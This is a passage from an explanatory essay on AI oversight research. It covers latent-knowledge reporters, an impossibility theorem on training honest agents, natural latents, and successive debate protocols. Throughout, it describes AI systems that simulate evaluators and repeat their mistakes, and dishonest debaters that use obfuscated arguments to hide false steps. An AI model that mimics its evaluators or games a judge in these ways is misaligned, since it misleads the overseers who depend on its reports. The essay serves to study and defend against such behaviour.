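where Pr_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's model. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 percent accuracy is honest even on the occasion when they are wrong, but that call is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the truth. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones, if somebody could tell which answers are true.

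In practice an evaluator, E, makes that judgment from whatever it can observe, and the agent scores a point when its answer matches E's verdict. The evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives E's verdict an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

They first consider an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Random slips in 5 percent of the labels are not learnable, because the right verdict is still the most likely one. In the invented hospital, staff make a learnable mistake when they overlook a patient, because the model sees that they have entered nothing and can predict that they will call the patient stable. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly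 capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose that staff label 10,000 patients and miss ten deteriorations. An honest reporter that recognises all ten deteriorations matches 9,990 of the labels, while one that predicts the staff's verdicts matches all 10,000. If the hospital uses debates to correct nine of the ten wrong labels, the honest reporter matches 9,999, but a reporter that predicts the corrected labels can still match all 10,000. If an obfuscated argument predictably misleads the judge, training on the resulting labels would therefore teach the reporter to repeat the judge's mistake.

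The impossibility theorem covers the case with no mistakes in training. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes on at least one distribution outside training. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training may return any of them. The theorem concludes that training may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof goes as follows:

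1. Take two goals. One is to give the most probable value of Y, and the other is to match E.
2. During training E is always right, so the same ways of answering are best for both goals.
3. On some distribution outside training E is wrong, and there the best answers for the two goals differ.
4. Consider an agent that is as good as possible at matching E on every distribution. Such an agent exists, and by step 2 it also gets the highest possible score in training.
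5. Since training may return any agent with that score, it may return this one, which answers wrongly where E is wrong.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that each question clearly refers to one variable. They therefore don't address a model that has no variable for diamonds. This omission does not weaken the result, because an AI should be easier to question if it shares all its concepts with people. The result on learnable mistakes needs further conditions, including that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score.

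The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training may return any agent with a perfect score. If one of those agents is dishonest, then training may return a dishonest agent. The theorem gives no probability, so it applies even to a method that would produce an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But real training methods favour some networks over others with the same score, so the broader claim follows only if developers do not know which networks their method favours, as is the case today.

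The paper does not discuss debate. If developers use debates to produce labels and train a separate reporter on them, the judge's verdict serves as E, and the theorem applies as long as the debates would go wrong in at least one kind of case outside training. Obfuscated arguments are a good reason to expect such cases. The theorem fits less well when the system being trained is itself a debater, because E reaches a verdict independently of the agent's answer, whereas a debater tries to influence the verdict and faces an opponent who does the same. The same reasoning would apply if the best strategies for arguing honestly and for arguing to win were the same in training and different elsewhere, but Friedl and colleagues prove nothing about this case.

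### Breaking the tie between the reporters

A solution therefore has to favour the honest reporter for some reason other than its score. Christiano and colleagues looked for such a reason in how each reporter computes its answers. The direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables, while the human simulator needs a complete model of a person's reasoning, so training could favour the direct translator by rewarding simplicity. But a model of a person has a fixed size, and the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, until the simulator is the simpler of the two.

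Another idea, which can fail, was to penalise reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. The predictor calculates whether the diamond will be stolen before it calculates what the whole video will show, so the direct translator can answer earlier. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can find either fact will say that the diamond is safe.

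Christiano and colleagues also considered checking a reporter's answers against each other. If it reports tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical case where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably simulating a person. They argued that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, but thought this argument was far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50 percent. As an emergency measure, the group suggested training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. This works if at least one reporter is honest about the case in question.

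Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to break the tie by telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator was, then describing a more reliable evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with the description of an evaluator who could not be swayed. Its rate of false agreement was 22 percent, compared with 48 percent for a model trained without descriptions, and its accuracy was 74 percent, compared with 52 percent. The model learned to follow the description in six of nine training runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

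This result is encouraging, but it comes from a much easier case than the vault. Whenever false agreement earned less than 1 point, the honest answer already scored highest, so the training data separated honesty from flattery, which the vault's training data never does. A hospital could describe an evaluator who knows about every missed patient, but the model might answer with what an unusually good doctor would believe.

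The theorem would not apply to feedback based on the model's internal activity, because the score would no longer depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues leave this kind of feedback to future work. Christiano and colleagues warn that someone would still have to choose between rival interpretations of the same activity, and that a reporter can artificially create the structure researchers hope to find when the true translation is very complicated.

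### Whether AI systems share human concepts

The counterexamples are much weaker if a capable AI is bound to develop a simple internal version of "diamond" or "deteriorating". The alignment researcher Wentworth defends the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same summaries. If this is true, the dictionary would stay short however large the predictor became, and a preference for simple reporters might be enough to select a faithful translation.

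Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such sharing is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
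- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions. Either state is enough to determine the temperature, and the two states are independent given the temperature.

The theorem covers every Bob whose variable satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's if and only if Λ is a natural latent. If it is, Λ can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share, all of which Bob's variable must contain. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure only if Λ can be calculated from either one.

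The guarantee still holds approximately when the two conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

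In the hospital, advanced deterioration could be a natural latent between the heart-rate trace and the blood tests, because it shows clearly in both. Early deterioration may show too faintly in each to be identified from either alone. "Staff have recorded concern" could also be a natural latent, between the nursing notes and the orders for hourly readings. The network would contain both concepts, and the theorem would not determine which of them V is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to do the hard work of working out which words refer to which latents.

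A commenter in an online discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining. A diamond behind a perfectly rigged camera is one example. A reply agreed and added that the theorem guarantees nothing for agents whose predictions agree only approximately, though partial workarounds exist. This seriously limits how the theorem applies to the hospital, which consults the AI because it predicts better than the staff do.

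How far concepts converge in practice is an open question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, that networks appear to represent many human concepts, and that researchers can often merge separately trained networks. Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might think mostly in human concepts, but also that some of their thinking might have no short explanation and that they might become harder to understand as they surpass people. The examples of convergence mostly involve concepts people already had words for, so they are weak evidence about a pattern in patients that no doctor has named.

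## First mathematical responses, 2023 and 2024

Even if an AI shares every human concept, an honest debater still has to find the false step in a long argument about those concepts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented the first protocol that provably lets a debater with realistic computing power find that step. The proof covers only arguments in which people could have judged every step. In 2024 Brown-Cohen tried to extend the approach to arguments that people cannot follow in full, but the problem of obfuscated arguments reappeared.

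### Writing out every step

In computer science, an oracle answers any question in one step without showing how. Here the oracle is human judgement. A task is a list of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call on the oracle.

For example, a researcher wants to know from published studies whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so the procedure has to call the oracle for every study.

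Suppose that carrying out the instructions takes T steps. The debate then has three moves:

1. Alice writes out all T steps. Wherever the instructions call for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it uses, and asks a person at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

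The proof is short. If Alice's answer is true, she can write a correct record, and Bob has no error to point to. If her answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the true answer. Bob finds that step by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his record with hers.

The honest debater does about T log T work, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of a position in the record. The judge needs only one human answer, however large T is. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge work within tight limits. The dishonest debater loses even with no limit on its work. The hope in 2018 was that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and this is now a theorem for this class of tasks.

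### Judges who disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so a realistic oracle has to be random. This brings back a problem Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018, in which a dishonest debater chooses the noise.

The 2023 protocol prevents this. At each uncertain step, Alice states the probability p of a "yes". A copy of each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and record "yes" if it is at most p. If either debater's number is random, the result is also random, and the other debater cannot steer it. Bob can still stop the debate when he thinks p is wrong. For example, if Alice said that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in some study, the judge then asks many raters and compares their answers with her figure.

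The theorem for this version requires a limit on how sensitive the task is. If every probability in the oracle changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer "yes" must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. Computing an average over a population easily meets this condition, but computing whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because one wrong answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with K², and the honest debater wins at least three times in five. Repeating the debate about 70 times and taking the majority raises that to about 95 percent.

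"A constant number of judgements" means that the number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. Even with K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The computer-checked version has different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust those.

This rule requires many ratings for conjunctive arguments. If a conclusion depends on 60 uncertain judgements all being correct, K can be close to 60, which multiplies the number of ratings by about 3,600. If it depends on all T judgements being correct, K² can exceed T, in which case the judge might as well check every judgement.

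### Why the error can't hide, and the price

In the 2020 argument trees, the dishonest debater split each claim with a question that neither side could answer. The 2023 protocol has no such questions, because a person could judge every step and either AI can predict it. Bob can read the record from the top and repeat its steps as easily as Alice wrote them, even if there are a million.

Alice can also propose her own plan for answering a question and justify it step by step. People must then be able to judge each step of the justification too.

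The protocol is still subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described, under which a judge can trust only what the honest debater has the resources to verify, but the judge has to do almost none of the verifying. The whole argument must still exist in a form people could have judged, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a "key requirement, and limitation". Their 2026 result about how few bits a judge has to read has the same limitation, because Alice's record is still as long as the computation.

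Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether the second debater is necessary. They object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. The objection about ability is weaker against this protocol, because the honest side wins against any opponent as long as it can carry out the T steps itself. But the protocol still needs a truthful debater, since the theorem gives no guarantee if Bob sees the error and keeps quiet.

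Chen and colleagues prove that a single AI is enough when the conclusion survives a small fraction ε of wrong oracle answers. In their most efficient version, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation. But if the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all unless an opponent points to the error. An argument that rules out thirty routes from staff concern to V depends on every answer in this way, so the judge needs a second AI, Bob, to point to any error.

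### A second oracle for what only the AI knows

Brown-Cohen's post of June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, answers the objection that some of what an AI does may not break down into steps that people can judge. It relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, so a version of the AI's work that people can judge should exist. However, the polynomial could be n¹⁰⁰, in which case ten steps for the AI would become 10¹⁰⁰ for people. People are likely to need more steps than the AI wherever it has learned a quick rule from data, because the argument for the rule may be as long as the data.

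The post therefore adds a second oracle, D, to represent the AI's learned shortcuts. Like the human oracle, H, it can answer a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H cannot. Both debaters can consult D, but the judge can consult only H. A further assumption is that each answer from D has a longer derivation whose steps people can judge.

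Suppose that the AI's own argument has t steps, each of which asks D one question, and that each of D's answers takes t human-judgeable steps to derive. Writing everything out would take t² steps. The two-level protocol tries to avoid this:

1. Alice writes out the t steps of the AI's argument, with D's answers.
2. Bob points to one answer that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the t human-judgeable steps behind that answer alone.
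4. Bob points to one of these steps.
5. The judge checks it with at most one question to a person.

Alice has written 2t steps instead of t². With t = 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of 1,000,000. The difference grows if the argument has more levels, each written in terms of the one below.

| Levels | Steps in the full human-judgeable version | Steps Alice would write in the debate |
|---|---|---|
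| 1 | 1 thousand | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 4,000 |

This depends on Bob having the same shortcuts as Alice. Irving later wrote that if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot answer, so any such protocol needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. Using two copies of the same model is the natural way to get that guarantee.

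### What "I don't know" does to the saving

Sharing D does not help when D has no answer. Alice can write an argument in which D would return "I don't know" at each of the t steps, and answer "yes" or "no" anyway. In the worst case, exactly one of her answers is wrong and she doesn't know which. To find the error, Bob has to work through the human-judgeable derivation of every answer, which again takes t² steps, a million instead of 2,000.

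The factoring example from 2020 shows that Alice can do this with almost no work, by claiming that each of t intervals contains no prime factor.

In the discussion below the post, a reply distinguished this from a weaker and more common kind of obfuscation. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice may give the best answer she has found so far while knowing that more work could turn up a better one. Bob can beat her if he has more computing time, so one test is to give each side the extra time in turn and see whether the verdict changes. An AI that offers the best account of V it has found so far might be open to this test. Factoring is a harder case because a little more work usually gains nothing until somebody finds a factor.

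### A test problem with a secret answer

As a remedy, the post proposes letting Bob show that Alice is claiming knowledge she does not have. In the factoring debate, Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He then asks the copy the same kind of question that Alice claimed she could answer.

With small numbers, Bob might pick the primes 101 and 113 and hand over their product, 11,413. The copy has to say whether there is a prime factor from 1 to 20, from 21 to 40, and so on up to 120. If it answers "no" every time, as Alice did, Bob reveals 101, and the judge can check with one division that it is a factor. With primes hundreds of digits long, the copy could not work out the answer, but Bob would still know it.

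In cryptography, a trapdoor is secret information that makes a hard problem easy. At each level of the modified protocol, Bob can either point to a step in Alice's record, as before, or give the copy a trapdoor problem. If the copy answers "yes" or "no", Bob may continue the debate on his own problem, whose answer he knows. If it answers "I don't know", he has to go back to Alice's record.

Two things must hold for this to work:

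- Bob can produce problems of the relevant kind together with their answers.
- The copy cannot tell his problems from the ones that come up in real debates.

If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, for instance, the copy might recognise the number as a test and truthfully say that it doesn't know.

### A problem that nobody can plant

The post gives an example in which Bob cannot produce the problem. A cryptographic hash function h scrambles a string of bits into a shorter one. Anyone can compute h, but nobody knows how to control its output. The puzzle is to take a random string x and find a string w such that hashing the two together gives all zeros. Such puzzles serve as "proof of work" because the only known way to solve them is to try one w after another.

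To plant an answer, Bob needs a pair x and w for which h(x, w) is all zeros, but finding one is as infeasible as solving the puzzle he wanted to set. He can avoid this difficulty by giving the solver both x and a target y, and asking for a w with h(x, w) = y. He picks x and w at random, computes y, and keeps w to himself. Nobody can feasibly tell his y from a random one.

The post's tentative explanation is that Bob needs to be free to choose the output, so that he can start from the answer. If the target is fixed in advance, he has to solve the problem forwards.

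Assuming that every type of problem comes up about as often as its opposite might guarantee this freedom, but it would require debaters to cope with problems that they have no efficient way to solve. Under this assumption, Bob could pick a problem and a candidate answer at random, then present whichever version the candidate solves. However, the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, finding a route through a network that is shorter than some length is easy, while finding one that is longer and never visits the same point twice is NP-hard.

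### The copy that admits ignorance

A reader of the post raised a more basic objection, asking why the copy wouldn't just say "I don't know". Alice might know the factors of the disputed number, perhaps because somebody gave them to her, but not the factors of Bob's number. The copy would notice the difference and say so. Its ignorance of Bob's factors would then be no evidence that Alice is bluffing about the disputed number.

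The reply accepted that the protocol still needed an argument that the two problems are about equally difficult. Without one, a copy that keeps answering "I don't know" to similar problems doesn't count as evidence against Alice's claim to know this one. The team did not know how to state that kind of similarity in a useful form, so it could not make the protocol work. It was preparing a different protocol, and published prover-estimator debate in 2025.

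### The missing steps between V and its meaning

To use the 2023 protocol on the invented hospital's model, people would need instructions they accept as settling what V means, and Alice would need to write out every step from the variable to its meaning. The arithmetic part of that record is easy to produce because a network mostly multiplies and adds. Alice can list every operation that gave V its value for one patient, Bob can repeat them, and a judge can check any single one with a calculator. This part could prove that V was high at 02:10, but it would contain nothing about deterioration.

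So the instructions have to bring in human judgement. Suppose Alice has to predict, for each of ten thousand patients, whether a doctor reading the staff's entries would say that the patient is deteriorating, and then compare her predictions with V. The protocol works as the theorem guarantees, and the judge has to ask a doctor about only one patient. But that doctor misses the same patients as the staff, so V will match the doctor's answers even if the chart account is true. The protocol therefore gives the answer that unlimited human judgement would have given, which in this case is the human simulator's answer.

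Under better instructions, Alice would delete each kind of staff entry in turn and run the model again. With thirty kinds of entry and ten thousand patients, this would take 300,000 runs. The protocol would help a lot here, because Bob can repeat the runs and the judge needs to look at only one. Alice and Bob would still dispute whether the thirty kinds cover every route by which staff concern can reach V. Alice can argue in her plan that they do, but only in steps that people can judge.

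An AI may know that V follows the charts without having any such argument, because it has seen how thousands of variables behave. In the two-oracle model, D answers the question and H does not. A derivation that humans could judge would have to retrace what the AI learned from all those examples, which could be far too long to write. If D also has no answer for some of the variables that make up V, a dishonest debater can fill in their meanings with guesses, and Bob again has to check every one.

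For a trapdoor challenge, Bob would need a test variable whose meaning he had planted. He might train a second hospital model on simulated patients, with staff entries made at random so that they carry no information about who is ill. A variable W that predicts intensive care in that model should track the patient's body. In another simulation, he could make the staff's entries the only useful signal. He would then give W to a fresh copy of Alice and ask which account is true. This resembles the hash puzzle with a free target, because Bob chooses the meaning first and lets training produce the variable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed a related test for alignment methods, in which a red team secretly trains misaligned goals into a model.

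Making W pass for a real variable would be much harder. A model trained on simulated patients may have cleaner internals than one trained on real patients, and a copy that notices this can answer carefully about W while Alice goes on guessing about V. If the copy says it doesn't know what W means, the reader's objection applies again, because nobody can measure how hard one variable is to interpret compared with another. Bob also can't plant a meaning unless he can specify it. If V stands for a pattern across forty signals that no doctor has named, he can't build a test variable that he knows is like it.

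## Prover-estimator debate, 2025, and its corrected proof, 2026

In the debates designed in 2023 and 2024, Bob had to point to a false step in Alice's argument or expose her as bluffing. His task is easier in prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither debater can locate the error in her argument, she can't, and Bob wins. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the protocol in June 2025. A revision of the accompanying paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), corrected the proof in July 2026.

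### How a round works

Alice first answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability p that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw then produces "yes" with probability p, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw agrees with her answer. After that, each round has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
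2. She splits the claim into q subclaims, which settle it by an agreed rule. For example, the claim may hold if all the subclaims are true, or if most of them are.
3. Bob takes the subclaims in order and gives each a probability, which can depend on how the earlier ones came out. A random draw with that probability then marks the subclaim true or false.
4. The rule turns the marks into a result, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice earns the result minus p if she said "too low", and p minus the result if she said "too high". If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
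5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

In the last round, human judgement, not random draws, decides the claim, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's p was from the verdict. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts for this verdict, so Alice cannot adapt them to the path the debate took. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the rewards grow by a fixed factor each round.

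The fourth step checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a 30 percent probability, but his estimates for the subclaims imply 80 percent. If Alice said "too low", she earns 0.5 on average, before this is multiplied by the factor for that round.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one subclaim to attack, so he had a one in ten chance of picking the false one.

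Now Bob can give the claim a probability of 0, because both debaters know it is false, and give each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false. He arranges his estimates so that exactly one subclaim comes out false in every draw. For instance, if the first nine have come out true, he gives the tenth a probability of 0. His estimates for the subclaims then agree with his estimate for the claim, and Alice earns nothing from the consistency check.

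She can still pick a subclaim and say that Bob's estimate of 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Even when she guesses well, her possible gain shrinks each round, because if she splits the chosen subclaim into ten more, Bob can spread his remaining doubt over them at 1 percent each.

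Alice now earns a little more for an honest argument than for an obfuscated one. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob spreads his doubt in the same way, she can pick any of them, say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. But after three rounds of splitting, Bob's estimate is wrong by only 0.001, so in long arguments of this kind the difference is too small to be useful.

### Arguments that tolerate mistakes

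The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that are robust to some errors. Suppose the probability of each subclaim is wrong by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of the conclusion is then wrong by at most ρ times ε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

If all q subclaims have to be true, ρ equals q, because Bob can put a doubt of only 1/q on each subclaim and still make the conclusion false in every draw. Suppose instead that a claim needs three of its four subclaims, and all four are true. To make the claim false in every draw, Bob has to mark at least two subclaims false each time, so he must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of the four, and ρ is 2. If only three of the four are true, marking any one of those three false is enough to make the claim false, and ρ is 3.

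The following table shows what this means for a dishonest Bob. The top claim and all the subclaims below it are true, but Bob gives the top claim a probability of 0.2, an error of 0.8. To avoid contradicting himself, he has to be wrong about the subclaims too. Alice always picks the subclaim where his error is largest.

| Rounds of splitting | Bob's error if three of four are needed | Bob's error if all four are needed |
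|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0008 |

Suppose the rewards double from one check to the next, from 1/32 at the first to 1 at the human verdict. When three of four subclaims are needed, Alice earns 0.025 no matter when Bob gives up the lie: 0.8 × 1/32 at the first check, 0.4 × 1/16 at the second, or 0.025 × 1 at the last. The lie makes the opening draw go against Alice, but this gains Bob only 0.0125, so he would do better to be honest.

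When all four are needed, he can keep lying until the last round and lose only 0.0008, so the lie is profitable. Preventing this would require rewards that grow fourfold at each check, and the first ones would be tiny.

Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. Over five rounds, claims that need three of their four subclaims require 2⁵ = 32 debates if all the subclaims are true. Claims that need all four require 4⁵ = 1,024, which is also the number of leaves, so debate has no advantage over checking every leaf.

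### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes two assumptions about the questions. The first is provability, which means that one version of Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in her own argument tree. The second is that each of her splits is ρ-stable. Suppose each assumption fails for at most a fraction γ of the questions. The results are then as follows:

- **Completeness:** on all but a fraction 2γ of the questions, an honest Alice expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
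- **Soundness:** for every Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that becomes smaller as Bob becomes larger.

With ρ = 2 and five rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. An Alice who answers 80 percent of the questions correctly earns at most 0.0125 plus the margin η. Developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded, as long as Bob is good enough to keep η well below 0.003.

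Soundness does not depend on either assumption, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable argument or subclaims that nobody can answer. When stability fails, only an honest Alice is worse off, because Bob can then defeat a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety.

Provability is needed because stability alone is too easy to get. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained that one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that many independent pieces of evidence always support its answer. The rewritten argument would be stable, but an AI might not know whether any piece of it was true.

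Soundness also holds only on average. If one patient in a thousand is deteriorating without any record of it, and Alice is wrong about exactly those patients, she loses only a thousandth of her reward.

### An estimator that exists but that nobody can compute

Bob needs estimates that Alice cannot gain from, but he doesn't have to know which subclaims are true. The proof builds these estimates by repeated correction, starting with a Bob who treats every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Suppose Alice gains on average by saying "too low" whenever a subclaim is about blood tests. The next version of Bob gives such subclaims higher probabilities, which reduces that gain. After a limited number of corrections, no such pattern is left. Then, on average over the questions, no test as simple as Alice's own strategy can distinguish the true answers from answers drawn using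 Bob's estimates.

The finished Bob is a circuit that applies all these corrections and can call on Alice's strategy at each step. Choosing the corrections requires comparing his estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run their procedure. They have proved that a good and fairly small Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him or a similar circuit.

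"Fairly small" is true only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. The size of Bob's circuit is at most in the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential factor comes from giving a separate probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. For q = 4, the part that depends on q is about 16,000. For q = 10 it is about 11 billion, and each further subclaim multiplies it by a little more than eight. This is an upper limit on what Bob needs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether he could be much smaller.

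Bob can use Alice's strategy because the two debaters must know the same things. If Alice alone knew which of her ten subclaims was false, she could always pick a true one and gain 0.1, or pick the false one, say "too high" and gain 0.9. For training, Irving suggested using similar models for the two debaters and letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. The proof also constructs Bob for an Alice whose strategy is already fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she is always rewarded for debating a well-trained opponent.

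### The error in the 2025 proof

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the revision.

The old definition assumed that Bob was wrong by at most ε about each subclaim given any answers to the earlier ones. This excluded a Bob whose errors occur together. Suppose a claim needs a majority of its 99 subclaims to be true. All 99 are true, but Bob marks each one false 1 percent of the time. If his errors are independent, he will almost never mark 50 false at once, so he will almost always get the conclusion right. But he could also mark all 99 true in 99 draws out of 100 and all 99 false in the other. He would still be wrong about each subclaim only 1 percent of the time, but he would also be wrong about the conclusion 1 percent of the time.

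In that one draw, once the first subclaim has come out false, he gives all the others a probability of 0, which is absurd. The old definition therefore excluded him. But that draw is so rare that Alice earns very little from it.

The corrected definition limits only Bob's overall error about each subclaim, so it covers errors that occur together. This makes stability harder to achieve. Under the old definition, Bob's error about a claim could be smaller than his errors about its subclaims, so errors could shrink on the way up the tree. Now Bob can always make the necessary subclaims fail together, so ρ is never less than 1. In the example with 99 subclaims, his best plan is to mark a random 50 of them false, giving ρ = 1.98.

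### A simpler protocol and a lower limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares four of the revision's six authors, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her split is too sensitive to mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

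Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a bad one. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single bad paper is enough to overturn the claim, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 2 and five rounds, that is at least 1/32 per debate, so 95 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95 percent probability. The bound holds for each question, not only on average, which matters for the one patient in a thousand. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Bob no longer has to estimate anything.

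Bob does not need to be clever in this protocol, which suggests that it works mainly because the argument is stable. Take the tree with 1,024 leaves in which each claim needs three of its four subclaims, and suppose Alice says that every claim is true. If the top claim is false, at least two of its subclaims must be false, at least two below each of those, and so on down to at least 32 false leaves. A judge who checked one leaf at random would have at least a 1 in 32 chance of finding a false one, the same as in the debate. The debate saves the work of writing out the tree, because Alice produces only 20 subclaims instead of 1,024 leaves. But it works for the kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that people could trust, one robust enough for a random search to expose its flaws.

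Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can request verdicts but not see how people reach them. To be right 95 percent of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × ρ^d verdicts, even if they can see the whole tree. That is 29 verdicts for the tree above and 922 for one in which every claim needs all four subclaims. The total includes predictions of human judgement that Bob looks up for himself, so the limit is consistent with the doubly-efficient debate of 2023, where the judge needs one verdict but Bob repeats every step. The proof assumes that every leaf is a different question.

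To go further, a protocol would have to use more than the verdicts of human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether weaker knowledge of it would help. They also mention the possibility of exploiting Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol barely uses.

### Barnes's assessment

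Barnes commented on the protocol soon after it came out in 2025. She was impressed that anyone had formalised the problem and proved something meaningful about it. But she did not think the result should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she thought the paper's title was a bit misleading. In her view, the protocol did not solve the examples in the original 2020 post.

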